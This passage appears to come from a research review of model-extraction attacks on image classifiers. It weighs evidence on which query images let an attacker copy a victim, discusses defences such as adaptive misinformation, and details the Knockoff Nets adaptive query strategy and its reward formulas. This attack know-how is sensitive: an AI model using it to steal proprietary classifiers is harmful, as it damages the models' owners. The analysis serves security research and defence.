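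Atli and colleagues confirmed that the attack works, but noted that it assumes the attacker has pretrained networks to build the copy on, an unlimited supply of natural photographs, and a service that returns the whole probability vector. In their tests, the copies got worse when the victim was a small network trained from scratch for its task, when the service returned only the top class, and when the attacker chose a narrow set of query images. On most of the tasks, a filter could also distinguish the attacker's photographs from the pictures an honest customer would send.

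This offers little reassurance to owners of classifiers. Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would know what the service is for and would collect suitable pictures from public datasets, search engines or companies that sell data. Such an attacker gets a better copy, and the filter stops working because the attacker's queries look like ordinary users' queries. Atli and colleagues therefore ended up more worried about copying in general, despite their doubts about copying with unrelated photographs.

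### The victim as a labelling oracle

An attacker who already has suitable pictures lacks only the labels. Jagielski and colleagues call a victim that supplies the labels a "labeling oracle". One of their victims was a network with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. Its top prediction was correct for 84.2% of pictures on ImageNet's 1,000-class test. Their attacker had ImageNet's training photographs without the labels, and aimed to train a better ImageNet classifier on those photographs using the victim's answers than the real labels would have produced.

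This attacker has a lot to gain, because the answers reflect what the victim model learned from a billion other pictures. But the attacker first needed a large collection of exactly the right kind of photograph.

Papers on extraction commonly claim or assume that the attacker saves on both collecting images and labelling them. Shafran and colleagues argue that this is often not the case. In the version of their paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, they conclude that access to in-distribution images matters more to an attack's success than the other factors, including the attacker's policy for choosing queries, which would mean that the attacker mainly saves on labelling.

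How useful a classifier's labels are to an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can get suitable images. Anyone can photograph birds or download pictures of them, and the main expense is finding people who can tell sparrow species apart. An attacker who can get labels from a bird classifier therefore gets most of its value. Retina scans are harder to obtain because hospitals hold them and patients have a say in who sees them, so an attacker who needs real scans may have nothing to send to the classifier.

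The argument also applies to attackers who never set out to collect task images. If one photograph in ten in a pool happens to show a bird, a random draw of 60,000 would contain about 6,000 bird photographs, roughly as many as were in the CUBS200 victim's whole training set. A paper could truthfully describe the pool as a general collection of photographs, yet most of the copy's accuracy might come from the bird photographs.

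### Why off-task answers can be useless

The toy classifier from Shafran and colleagues, which divides a plane in two, makes the reasoning precise. In the middle stretch, the only one that matters for the task, the border is the line

y = a·x

with one unknown number, the slope a. That is all there is to find if the same line continues everywhere.

Now let the border bend at x = b on the right and continue with a different slope c:

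y = a·b + c·(x − b), for x > b

If the border also bends on the left, at its own position and with its own slope, it has five unknown numbers: three slopes and two positions. A second bend on each side raises the total to nine, with five slopes and four positions. An attacker who doesn't know where the middle lies must estimate all of them. The minimums of two, six and ten queries come from adding one to the number of unknowns. With hard labels the attacker would need more queries, because each answer reveals only which side of the border a point is on.

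Queries in the wrong place may not reveal the middle slope at all. Suppose the middle slope is 1, the bend is at x = 2 and the slope after it is 3. Beyond the bend, the border is y = 3x − 4. A middle slope of 2 with a bend at x = 4 gives the same line beyond x = 4. An attacker who queries only points beyond x = 4 can learn that line perfectly and still not know whether the middle slope is 1 or 2.

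An attacker who knows where the middle lies doesn't have this problem, because two well-placed queries there are enough, no matter how often the border bends elsewhere. For a real classifier, in-distribution images provide this knowledge, because they come by definition from the region that matters.

The example proves that off-task answers can be useless, but not that they usually are. Shafran and colleagues could put the bends wherever they liked, whereas in a trained network the same weights produce the answers inside and outside the task. The borders outside the task are therefore unlikely to be independent of those inside it. Only experiments can establish how closely the two are related.

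### A victim built from two models

To try the idea on images, Shafran and colleagues built victims whose off-task behaviour really is separate. In a hybrid victim, one model answers the queries that belong to the task and another model answers the rest:

H(x) = F(x) if x belongs to the task

H(x) = G(x) otherwise

Here F is the classifier that customers pay for. A hybrid bird classifier gives F's answers to a customer who sends bird pictures, so the customer notices nothing unusual, but it gives G's answers to an attacker who sends pictures of furniture. If G has nothing in common with F, those answers contain no information about how F tells birds apart, however many pictures the attacker sends. This is the same situation as the bent border, with G in place of the outer stretches.

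Shafran and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67, which cover coarse categories, fine distinctions between birds, and whole scenes. They also included a baseline attacker who holds a sample of the victim's true training data. The baseline matters because a sophisticated attack may do no better than someone with a few real task images and no particular method. They concluded from these comparisons that the attacker's prior access to data matters most.

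The reference copies in Knockoff Nets fit this conclusion, since they beat the ImageNet copies on all four tasks with far fewer pictures.

How much a factor seems to dominate, though, depends on how far the researchers vary it. Replacing the victim's own training images with unrelated photographs is about as large a change in the data as an attacker could face, and much larger than replacing random selection with a cleverer way of selecting from the same pool. The finding is useful to an attacker deciding where to spend effort, but a better selection method than the existing ones could change the ranking of the two factors.

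### Is the information missing, or can an owner remove it?

An ordinary victim, unlike the hybrid, uses one network for every image. A bird classifier computes the same features from a picture of a sofa as from one of a wren, which would explain how the copy in Knockoff Nets learned about tomatoes from pictures of other things.

This makes the hybrid experiment easy to misread. An attacker might send the same 60,000 photographs to an ordinary victim and to a hybrid that contains the same F. The two victims would differ only in their answers to the off-task photographs. If the hybrid yields a worse copy, one explanation is that the ordinary victim's answers to those photographs were helping the attacker. A large drop in the copy's quality would then support the first view, at least for ordinary victims, because it would mean that off-task photographs had been providing information.

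The other explanation is that G's answers do harm. They are wrong as examples of F's behavior, and thousands of them can spoil a copy that would have been fine without them. Training a copy without the off-task photographs would distinguish the two explanations. If that copy is as good as one trained on the ordinary victim's full set of answers, the off-task photographs were contributing nothing, but if it is clearly worse, they were useful.

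Owners can also use the hybrid's design as a defence. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a service that detects out-of-distribution inputs and deliberately answers them incorrectly. In tests against existing attacks, this lowered the copies' accuracy by up to 40%, while the owner's classifier lost less than 0.5%.

Photographs of the wrong things may not have supplied the missing 40%. As with the hybrid, the result is ambiguous, because the defence's false answers may have done active damage. The two meanings of "out-of-distribution" add another ambiguity. A detector that reacts to a picture's source may flag a Flickr sparrow because it looks different from the sparrows in the victim's training set. In that case the defence also corrupts the answers to pictures of the right things, and some of the lost accuracy was due to them. The two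 meanings may also explain why the researchers who proposed the defence wrote that existing attacks "invariably use out of distribution data", while Shafran and colleagues hold that success depends on in-distribution data.

The hybrid therefore shows that an attacker with unrelated photographs relies on the victim behaving in a related way on and off its task, and that an owner can break this link. An attacker with real task images relies on it much less, because the owner can't corrupt the answers to those images without also giving wrong answers to paying customers. This version of the doubters' case is hard to dispute, but it is narrower than the claim about what photographs can teach. Evidence from ordinary victims would be needed to show that their off-task answers are worthless.

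The copies of the digit and retina classifiers give defenders of the first view some of that evidence, since ImageNet is unlikely to contain many retina scans. But the retina copy was the weakest of the four in Knockoff Nets, so doubters can reply that the relevance of the photographs still matters.

Defenders of the first view have a further argument that holds even if the doubters are right about the cause. If a copy of a bird classifier owes its accuracy to the birds in the pool, the attacker still didn't have to find those birds, label them or even know that the victim classified birds, because a large, varied collection happened to include them. For subjects that people photograph often, "use any large, varied set" can be good advice whether the useful part is the whole set or a tenth of it. It is poor advice for subjects that rarely appear in general collections, such as medical scans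 or parts on a production line, and the owners of those classifiers may have the most to lose.

### Problems with how researchers test attacks

Experiments in published attacks are mostly not comparable, which limits how much of this researchers can settle by comparing them. For their 2025 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of machine-learning models and examined the 47 that attack image classifiers. They looked for each paper's threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Only a small fraction gave one explicitly, and in some of those the experiments didn't follow it. For the rest, Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer the assumptions from the experiments.

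Oliynyk and colleagues then sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows. Their scheme has four kinds of data (images from the victim's own distribution, images of the same subject from elsewhere, unrelated images, and no real images at all), three kinds of answer (hard labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients), and two options for whether the copy shares the victim's architecture. They consider a comparison fair only within one of the 24 resulting combinations. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers. A quarter of the combinations have no papers, and a third have at most one.

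Researchers have given the least attention to attackers who hold images of the same subject as the classifier's training data, but from a different source. Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most practical case for image classifiers. Atli and colleagues also worried most about this attacker, who knows what the service does and looks for similar pictures. Much of the research has focused on attackers who know very little, because an attack that works with so little knowledge is more alarming.

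Researchers classify the attacker's data inconsistently. When the victim is trained on half of a dataset and the attacker gets the other half, some papers call the attacker's half original data and others call it related data. Some attacks count as "data-free" even though the attacker trains an image generator on real photographs and queries the victim with its output. When a supposedly unrelated pool shares classes with the victim's task, some researchers delete those classes and others keep them and report the overlap.

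The survey counts an attacker's data as unrelated if more than half of it shows something other than the victim's classes. An attacker could therefore send 60,000 photographs, 29,000 of them showing the victim's classes, and still count as using unrelated data. The rule is reasonable for sorting papers, but it can't help decide between the two explanations in this dispute, because several of the victims in Knockoff Nets were trained on fewer than 29,000 pictures.

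Even fewer papers report pretraining. Of the 47 papers, 29 don't mention whether the copy started from pretrained weights. In the other 18, the copy started from scratch in nine, from pretrained weights in seven, and both ways in two. Only seven papers report whether the victim was pretrained. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore had to leave pretraining out of their comparison, so two attacks within one of the 24 groups may still differ in pretraining, which could explain why one did better. Knockoff Nets used ImageNet for both networks' starting weights and as one of its main query pools, and the final accuracies alone don't show how much each use contributed.

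Researchers also disagree on what to measure. The three common scores are accuracy, agreement and transferability, and none of them appears in all 47 papers. Transferability is how often adversarial images that the attacker made to fool the copy also fool the victim. Stronger alterations fool networks more easily, and the maximum strength ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the 12 papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues collected settings. A higher transferability score may therefore come from heavier alterations rather than a better copy.

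Relying on small pictures in ten classes also limits the evidence. Only eight of the papers used CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures but 100 classes. Attacks that succeed on the easiest sets don't always succeed on harder ones. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues cite an attack with noise images that works against MNIST classifiers but fails against CIFAR-10 ones.

Proponents of this view recommend that researchers state the attacker's data, what the target classifier returns for each query, the architectures of the target and the copy, any pretraining, and the query budget. They also recommend reporting how often the copy agrees with the target, along with its accuracy. They ask for experiments that test each part of an attack separately, and for researchers to publish their failures. A photograph collection that produced a bad copy is direct evidence against the claim that any large,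 diverse set will work, but few researchers have a reason to write a paper about one.

They recommend that researchers check the attacker's images for overlap with the victim's training or test images, including unintended overlap, and consider removing any overlapping images. This would help test the doubters' explanation. If a copy owes its accuracy to a small share of relevant pictures, it should get much worse without them, even if the attacker replaces them with an equal number of others.

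## How closely the query images must resemble the task

If a copy learns mostly from the small share of relevant pictures in a large pool, it should be good at the classes the pool contains and poor at the rest. Knockoff Nets allows a rough check because Orekondy and colleagues counted the class overlap by hand for their two main query pools.

| Victim | Classes also in ILSVRC | Classes also in OpenImages |
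|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 108 of 256 (42%) | 114 of 256 (44%) |
| Indoor67 | 10 of 67 (15%) | 4 of 67 (6%) |
| CUBS200 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Diabetic5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The overlap between the classes in the query images and those in the task only loosely predicts the quality of the copy. With query images from ILSVRC, relative accuracy was highest for Caltech256 (0.96) and lowest for Diabetic5 (0.82), as the overlap would suggest. But the indoor and bird copies both reached 0.89, although ILSVRC shares 15% of the indoor classes and only 1% of the bird classes. The indoor copy did better with OpenImages (0.93), which shares fewer of the indoor classes.

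Orekondy and colleagues also compared a copy's performance on classes that appeared in its query photographs with its performance on classes that did not. The copies did better on the seen classes, but performance on the unseen ones was still above 70%. Similarly, the bird copy had an overall accuracy of 68.0%, almost all of it from species that were not among the pool's categories, since ILSVRC lacks 198 of the 200. This rules out the crudest version of the doubters' explanation, in which a copy learns only the classes it has pictures of.

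The researchers also varied the overlap by degrees, running the attack with smaller fractions of the images or categories in the pool that combined all their collections. Randomly chosen queries worked about equally well at every setting. This is weak evidence that overlap doesn't matter, because the test could hardly have come out otherwise. The victims' training images made up such a small share of the full pool that removing most of them barely changes what the attacker sends. And if the researchers shrank the whole pool at random, the mixture stayed the same.

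### Few shared classes, but plenty of birds

About 60 of ILSVRC's 1,000 categories are kinds of bird, from ostriches to jays, even though its overlap with the victim's classes is only 1%. A random draw of 60,000 photographs therefore contains about 3,500 pictures of birds, more than half as many as the victim's training set. Most show species the victim wasn't trained to recognize, but a classifier that tells sparrows apart by their bills and the streaks on their breasts can also use those features in these pictures.

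A result in Knockoff Nets weakly suggests that pictures resembling the task are useful. Its adaptive strategy learns which categories of the pool to draw from, partly by favouring pictures that the victim classifies with confidence. When the victim was a bird classifier, the strategy drew mainly on birds and other animals. This shows which pictures produced the answers that the strategy rewards, but not that the copy would have failed without them.

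Class overlap can also understate how closely query images resemble an indoor-scene task, because it compares only the names of categories. A photograph filed under "dining table" may well show a dining room. Researchers disagree about whether CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share any classes. Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, write that they share none. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, follow earlier work in excluding ten of CIFAR-100's classes because they overlap with CIFAR-10.

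The bird result is therefore weak evidence for unrelated photographs, despite the very low overlap. The retina copy is a better example.

### Copies made from plainly unrelated pictures

Research on distillation provides cleaner tests. Developers sometimes want to compress a network after its training images have become unavailable, for example because the images were patients' records. Much like an attacker, they then have to train the student on other pictures. The main difference is that they own the teacher, so they can query it without limit and read its logits.

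Menghani and Ravi took a teacher that recognized handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy and trained a student on its outputs for the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Although its training included no digits, the student classified 96.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They also got good results on harder tasks, but with query images more similar to those of the task. A student for CIFAR-10 trained on CIFAR-100 images reached 79.5% (the teacher had 84.7%), and one for Caltech256 trained on OpenImages reached 64.0% (the teacher had 68.2%). The gap was much wider on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the best student trained on OpenImages alone reached 59.5% and its teacher 72.0%.

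In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues copied a house-number classifier that was 96.2% accurate. It had been trained on SVHN, a collection of about 73,000 small colour photographs of digits on buildings. They limited themselves to 50,000 different query images and used soft labels.

| Images sent to the house-number classifier | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.3% |
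| House numbers showing only five of the ten digits | 96.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 84.1% |

CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles worked better as queries for this digit classifier than MNIST's handwritten digits, and almost as well as photographs of house numbers. MNIST's images are all pale strokes on a black background, whereas CIFAR-10's have colours, shadows and cluttered backgrounds, as photographs of houses do. For this victim, variety and visual style evidently mattered more than subject. Truong and colleagues say the attack was easy because digits are simple to recognize, which is plausible given that even noise worked fairly well.

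Oliynyk and colleagues recommend running the test without overlapping images, and Nayak and colleagues came close to doing this on a harder task. The teacher in Nayak and colleagues' experiment was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.0% accuracy. They started with images of house numbers and added images from other collections until the teacher's predictions were spread more evenly over its ten classes. They kept the total no larger than the teacher's training set.

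| Images used to train the student | Accuracy of the student | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with small pictures) | 79.2% | 0.95 |
| House numbers and CIFAR-100 without the ten overlapping classes | 79.1% | 0.95 |
| House numbers, celebrity faces, fruit and vegetables | 76.3% | 0.92 |
| House numbers and celebrity faces | 75.9% | 0.91 |

TinyImageNet may share a few classes with CIFAR-10, but replacing it with CIFAR-100 pictures that share none barely lowered the student's accuracy. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a few matching classes. The remaining CIFAR-100 classes do include many other mammals, so the student still saw animals similar to cats and horses. Resemblance is a less likely explanation for the last two rows, which used house numbers and celebrities' faces. From these images, the student learned to tell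 ships from trucks and frogs from deer almost as well as a student trained on the teacher's own images, which reached 81.8% accuracy.

More recent results are similar. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation? (2024)* compared general photographs, specialized collections and synthetic images as substitutes for several teachers' training sets. Many substitutes, including some from other domains, gave results fairly close to those from the original images, and even quite unnatural synthetic images transferred a lot of knowledge. But students needed fewer examples when the images resembled the teacher's own, and images from other domains worked only if training was long enough. This inefficiency matters more to an attacker who pays for every answer than to a developer who owns the teacher.

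### One kind of victim and many kinds of query

Keeping the victim's task fixed while changing the query images shows where unrelated images stop working. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this in *DeepTracer* (2025) while testing a watermark, behaviour that an owner plants in a classifier to recognize stolen copies. They used the Knockoff Nets attack with soft labels against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Truong and colleagues ran a similar comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, with relative accuracy in brackets.

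| Images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Yang and colleagues (victim 85.7%) | Truong and colleagues (victim 95.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% (0.97) | 95.2% (1.00) |
| TinyImageNet | 81.4% (0.95) | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% (0.93) | 93.5% (0.98) |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in varied settings) | 75.8% (0.88) | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | – | 66.6% (0.70) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | – | 37.2% (0.39) |
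| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 31.9% (0.37) | – |
| Random noise | – | 10.0% (0.10) |

The copies scored 2 to 10 points below their victims when queried with varied colour photographs from collections other than CIFAR-10, and more than 50 points below when queried with grey pictures of digits or clothes. Menghani and Ravi used the same clothing pictures to make a digit classifier that was 96% accurate, while Yang and colleagues got a nearly useless classifier of animals and vehicles from them. How well a set of images works for copying therefore depends on what the victim classifies.

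In this comparison, NICO gave a worse copy than CIFAR-100 did, even though its subjects match those of CIFAR-10 better. The reason may be that NICO is a smaller collection with fewer kinds of subject.

Truong and colleagues concluded from their results that similarity to the victim's data is critical for complex tasks, and that an attacker who has to find a good substitute dataset may spend nearly as much as on training a model from scratch. They also blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with images of house numbers or handwritten digits, and found that the copy got worse as the added image made up more of the blend.

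The conclusion goes further than these results allow. The two collections that failed were pictures of digits, which are unvaried as well as unlike the task's images, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties. Telling 200 bird species apart is surely a more complex task than CIFAR-10, yet copies of bird classifiers made with ImageNet photographs reached relative accuracies of about 0.9. Truong and colleagues were also introducing an attack that needs no photographs, which they developed because they considered suitable ones hard to find. Their CIFAR-100 figure of 0.98 is weaker evidence against their conclusion than it seems, since both CIFAR collections come from the same larger set of images.

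The figure for house numbers depends heavily on how the researchers trained the copy. Nayak and colleagues got only 40.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using house numbers, but 72.3% (0.87 of the teacher's accuracy) when they also rotated, flipped and rescaled the pictures and added noise to them during training. An attacker could do the same, but would have to query the classifier again for each altered picture or assume that the original answer still applies.

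### When most answers name the same few classes

Random noise is the extreme case of an unsuitable query. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded only the top class for each. A copy trained on these answers agreed with the original classifier on 10.6% of test images, about what guessing would give. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs, agreement was 81.6%. For a clothing classifier, agreement was 17.6% with noise and 84.2% with photographs. Traffic signs were a partial exception. Noise gave 45.5% agreement there, but photographs still did twice as well.

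Pal and colleagues found that noise images work poorly as queries because the victim model assigns most of them to one class. The CIFAR-10 model classified most of the noise as "frog", and the MNIST model classified it mainly as the digit 6. An attacker who gets 100,000 predictions, nearly all for the same class, learns very little about the other nine.

Using images unlike the task's harms the copy less when the service returns probabilities instead of only the top label. Pal and colleagues trained a copy of an MNIST classifier on noise with hard labels, and it agreed with the original on only about 20% of test images. Nayak and colleagues trained an MNIST student on noise with soft labels, and it reached 81.6% accuracy. The two experiments used different networks and measures, but the gap is so large that the type of label probably explains much of it. Even if the top label is always "6",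 the other nine probabilities change from one image to the next, and the student can learn from those changes.

Real pictures can also fail. Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to their other four victims, which classified objects, birds, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. The resulting copies were 3.9% to 41.9% accurate, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% when the same victims were queried with ImageNet photographs. The collection has tens of thousands of scans, but they all show a reddish disc with blood vessels. Orekondy and colleagues recommend "any large diverse set", and these results show that a large set must also be diverse.

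The same problem appears in a milder form even when the attack works. Atli and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy's accuracy was within a few points of the victim's on most classes. But it was only 79% on horses, compared with the victim's 96%, and 84% on deer, compared with 95%. The victim had assigned either label to few of the 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker might add queries for the rare classes or discard some of the less confident answers.

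The figures don't prove that the copy made errors on horses and deer because it had too few images with those labels. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but only one category of horse and none of deer. The victim assigned few horse and deer labels because the pool had few pictures of either animal, and the copy may have needed such pictures. More pictures of other things that the victim mistakes for horses might not have helped as much.

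### Separating balance from content

Nayak and colleagues studied the balance of the answers directly. They suspected that a student's class boundaries become distorted when some classes get many answers and others almost none. Their remedy is simple:

1. Decide on the size N of the transfer set, and divide it by the number of classes C to get a quota of N/C images per class.
2. Take an image from the pool and ask the teacher for its class.
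3. Keep the image if that class still has room, and discard it otherwise.
4. Move on to another collection if the first one runs out before every quota is full.

Balancing noise queries changes the mix of labels the original classifier returns but not the kind of image, so comparing balanced with unbalanced noise is a fair test of balance. Balancing raised the student's accuracy from 81.6% to 92.9% on MNIST, from 33.5% to 70.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 14.4% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10. Balance clearly helps but isn't enough, since the CIFAR-10 student still misclassified about two images in three.

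Most of the 24-point gain that Nayak and colleagues credit to balancing probably came from better pictures. A student trained on house numbers alone reached 40.5% on CIFAR-10, and one trained on a balanced mixture of house numbers and TinyImageNet reached 64.9%. But TinyImageNet alone, without any balancing, gave 66.9%. When they balanced TinyImageNet by filling its gaps with house numbers, accuracy rose to 70.6%, a gain of less than 4 points.

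In another experiment, they compared the two factors directly. They kept the transfer set at about 10,000 images and varied how many of the ten classes appeared among the teacher's answers. They did this with both the CIFAR-10 training images and unrelated images.

| Classes among the answers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 19.6% | 34.5% | 46.1% | 58.9% | 71.2% |
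| House numbers and TinyImageNet | 23.4% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

Both rows rise steadily from left to right, so covering more classes helps whatever the pictures show. In the last column, where both sets are the same size and cover all ten classes, the training images score 27 points higher. Relevant pictures therefore help a great deal when the attacker can send only 10,000. With about 50,000 unrelated pictures and the added rotations and noise, the student closed most of that gap and reached 79.2%.

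Covering every class matters less in some cases. Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier using pictures of only five digits, and the copy was as good as the one trained on all ten. Soft labels can carry information about a class that is never the top prediction, and photographs of house numbers often show part of a neighbouring digit, which may have helped. The students in the CIFAR-10 experiment also learned from soft labels, but they seem to have learned almost nothing about the missing classes. An attacker can't tell in advance whether leaving out classes will make the copy worse.

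Balancing the classes is also expensive, because the service charges the attacker for discarded images too. If the attacker wants 5,000 images in every class and the victim model assigns its rarest label to one image in 1,000, filling that class by random search would take about 5 million queries.

### Why unrelated images can work at all

Nayak and colleagues leave open why a student can learn a task from unrelated pictures. Menghani and Ravi offer an intuition, using the example of a dog-breed classifier that has to label photographs of other animals. It will tend to call an Arctic wolf a husky or a malamute, and from this answer the student learns something about what makes a husky. Other animals may share only the fur or the size of some breed, and the student learns from the classifier's answers for them how much fur and size matter.

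A simplified case shows how far this can go. The last step of a typical image network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers have extracted from the picture. If h(x) is the list of d features for image x, then

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where w_k holds the weights for class k and b_k is a constant. After the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

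ln (p_k / p_1) = (w_k − w_1) · h(x) + (b_k − b_1)

If the attacker already has a network that computes the same features, only d + 1 numbers on the right are unknown for each class k, and every soft label supplies one equation for them. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions in this situation. Any d + 1 images are enough if none of the equations can be derived from the others. A ResNet-34 has 512 features at this stage, so 513 suitable photographs would reveal its last layer completely, whether they showed birds or furniture.

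The query images must be varied enough for the equations to determine all the weights. Suppose one feature measures how blue a picture is, and blue raises the victim's score for "ship" and lowers its score for "truck". This feature is zero in every grey picture, so its weight drops out of the equation. A copy trained only on grey pictures of clothes could give blue any weight and still match every answer, but it would then misclassify real ships. This would explain why Fashion-MNIST worked so poorly for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier, and why pictures of animals and vehicles worked so well for copying a classifier of house numbers. Noise has a similar weakness if all noise images produce nearly the same features.

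Real attackers don't have the victim's features, so they must learn them from the same answers or start from a pretrained network with similar features. That takes far more than 513 pictures, and the copied features are most reliable on the kind of pictures the copy was trained on. With hard labels, attackers learn only which logit was largest, so they need pictures on both sides of every boundary. Shafran and colleagues' argument also applies to the features, since an owner can make a victim use a different rule for unrelated pictures, as their hybrid victim does.

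Only limited evidence supports this account. When Menghani and Ravi plotted the digit teacher's internal representations, the pictures of clothes formed clusters, some of which lay closer to certain digits than to others. Nayak and colleagues used the teacher's last features to measure the Hausdorff distance between each transfer set and the teacher's training images. This distance is large if either set contains a point far from every point in the other. Accuracy generally rose as the distance fell. But between eight and ten classes of unrelated images, the distance stayed at 38.65 while accuracy still rose by 5 points, so this distance can't be the whole explanation. Neither study changed the features directly to see whether the copy changed with them.

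### Medical images as a hard case

By this reasoning, classifiers should be hardest to copy when they rely on details rarely found in ordinary photographs, as medical classifiers do. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. They judged ImageNet ill-suited because its pictures look so unlike medical ones, so they queried the classifier with frames from public ultrasound videos instead. Atli and colleagues worried most about this kind of attacker.

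The attacker could send 5,000 frames and received only the predicted class for each. The victim's accuracy was 90.2%. Four copies with different architectures, all trained on randomly chosen frames, reached between 62.3% and 71.3%, or 69% to 79% of the victim's accuracy. A new training method raised the best copy to 77.0%. Two radiologists scored 70.0% and 68.3%, so a copy can be much less accurate than its victim and still be worth stealing. The percentages correspond to a test set of 122 images, on which a difference of 5 points is only about six images.

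Pictures of the right kind therefore did not guarantee a close copy. The small budget and the hard labels surely account for part of the gap. The frames were also less varied than one would expect from their number, because they came from only 64 videos and neighbouring frames look much alike. Raj and colleagues also noticed that queries from outside the victim's own data often produced unbalanced labels.

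The results also do not show that ImageNet photographs would have worked less well than the ultrasound frames. The retina copies in Knockoff Nets and its repetition reached relative accuracies of 0.82 and 0.75 with ImageNet photographs, about the same as the gallbladder copies, but those attackers sent at least 12 times as many pictures and received full probabilities. Measuring how much the ultrasound frames helped would require sending the gallbladder classifier 5,000 ImageNet photographs under the same conditions.

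## Whether choosing the queries carefully helps

After choosing a pool of photographs, an attacker still has to decide which ones to send. ImageNet has 1.2 million, and the query budgets in these experiments usually cover only a few per cent of them. Picking photographs at random is simple but can waste queries, and balancing the answers across classes costs extra. To save money, the attacker has to identify useful photographs before paying to have them classified.

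Active learning methods are designed to choose queries carefully. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying a classifier as a form of active learning in which the learner makes up its own queries. An attacker with photographs instead picks queries from a fixed pool. This differs from ordinary active learning, where people label pictures of the task, because the classifier being copied supplies the labels and most of the pool may be unrelated to the task.

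### Learning which categories to draw from

The adaptive strategy in Knockoff Nets chooses a category and then draws images from it at random, so every image in the pool needs a category label. ILSVRC comes with labels for 1,000 categories, and an attacker could make labels for an unlabelled pool by clustering similar images. The labels don't have to match the victim's classes.

Orekondy and colleagues arranged the categories in a tree. For ILSVRC, a single root leads to 30 broad groups, which they found by clustering the categories by their average appearance, and the groups lead to the 1,000 categories. Each node z has a number H_t(z), its potential at step t. The attacker starts at the root and moves down one level at a time, choosing among the nodes below with probability

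π_t(z) = exp(H_t(z)) / Σ_z' exp(H_t(z'))

This is the softmax function again, with potentials in place of logits. At the bottom the attacker draws four pictures from the chosen category, sends them to the victim and computes a reward r_t from the answers. The reward then changes the potentials at each level of the path. The chosen node z_t and its alternatives z' move in opposite directions:

H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + α (r_t − r̄_t) (1 − π_t(z_t))

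H_{t+1}(z') = H_t(z') − α (r_t − r̄_t) π_t(z')

Here r̄_t is the average reward over recent steps, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn the chosen node, so later draws change the potentials less. This rule is the gradient bandit algorithm, a standard method for learning by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward.

Suppose a node leads to birds, dogs and furniture, all with potential 0 and therefore probability 1/3. The attacker draws birds for the first time, so α = 1, and gets a reward of 0.8 when the recent average is 0.5. The potential for birds rises by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, and the other two each fall by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The new probabilities are 40.3% for birds and 29.9% for each of the others. If the reward had been below average, birds would have become less likely.

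The second formula in Knockoff Nets has a plus sign, which is probably a misprint. With only two options, the plus sign would always change both potentials by the same amount, so the probabilities would never change.

### Three rewards

Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two largest probabilities:

R_cert = p_(1) − p_(2)

The reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. For the fox that came out as 0.70 dog, 0.25 cat and 0.05 truck, the reward is 0.45. A clear photograph of a dog might get 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, for a reward of 0.95. The idea is that a victim is most confident on the kind of picture it was trained on, so this reward should lead the attacker towards the victim's subject. It requires soft labels, because the gap for a hard label is always 1.

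An attacker who used only this reward might send thousands of dogs. The diversity reward counters this by favouring pictures that raise the average probability of some class:

R_div = Σ_k max(0, ȳ_{t,k} − ȳ_{t−Δ,k})

where ȳ_{t,k} is the victim's average probability for class k at step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the average for "truck" has risen from 0.10 to 0.14 while the other two have fallen, the reward is 0.04.

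The loss reward is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the copy's, so it is high where the two still differ. To calculate it, the attacker has to train a provisional copy during the attack. When using several rewards, Orekondy and colleagues rescaled each to lie between 0 and 1, subtracted its recent average and summed the results. After using up the query budget, they retrained the copy on the whole transfer set.

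### What the adaptive strategy gained

The table gives the accuracy of the copies after 60,000 queries, first with random and then with adaptive choice.

| Pool | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collections combined | 76.6% → 82.7% | 68.3% → 74.7% | 68.3% → 76.3% | 48.9% → 48.3% |
| ILSVRC | 75.4% → 76.2% | 68.0% → 69.7% | 66.5% → 69.9% | 47.7% → 44.6% |
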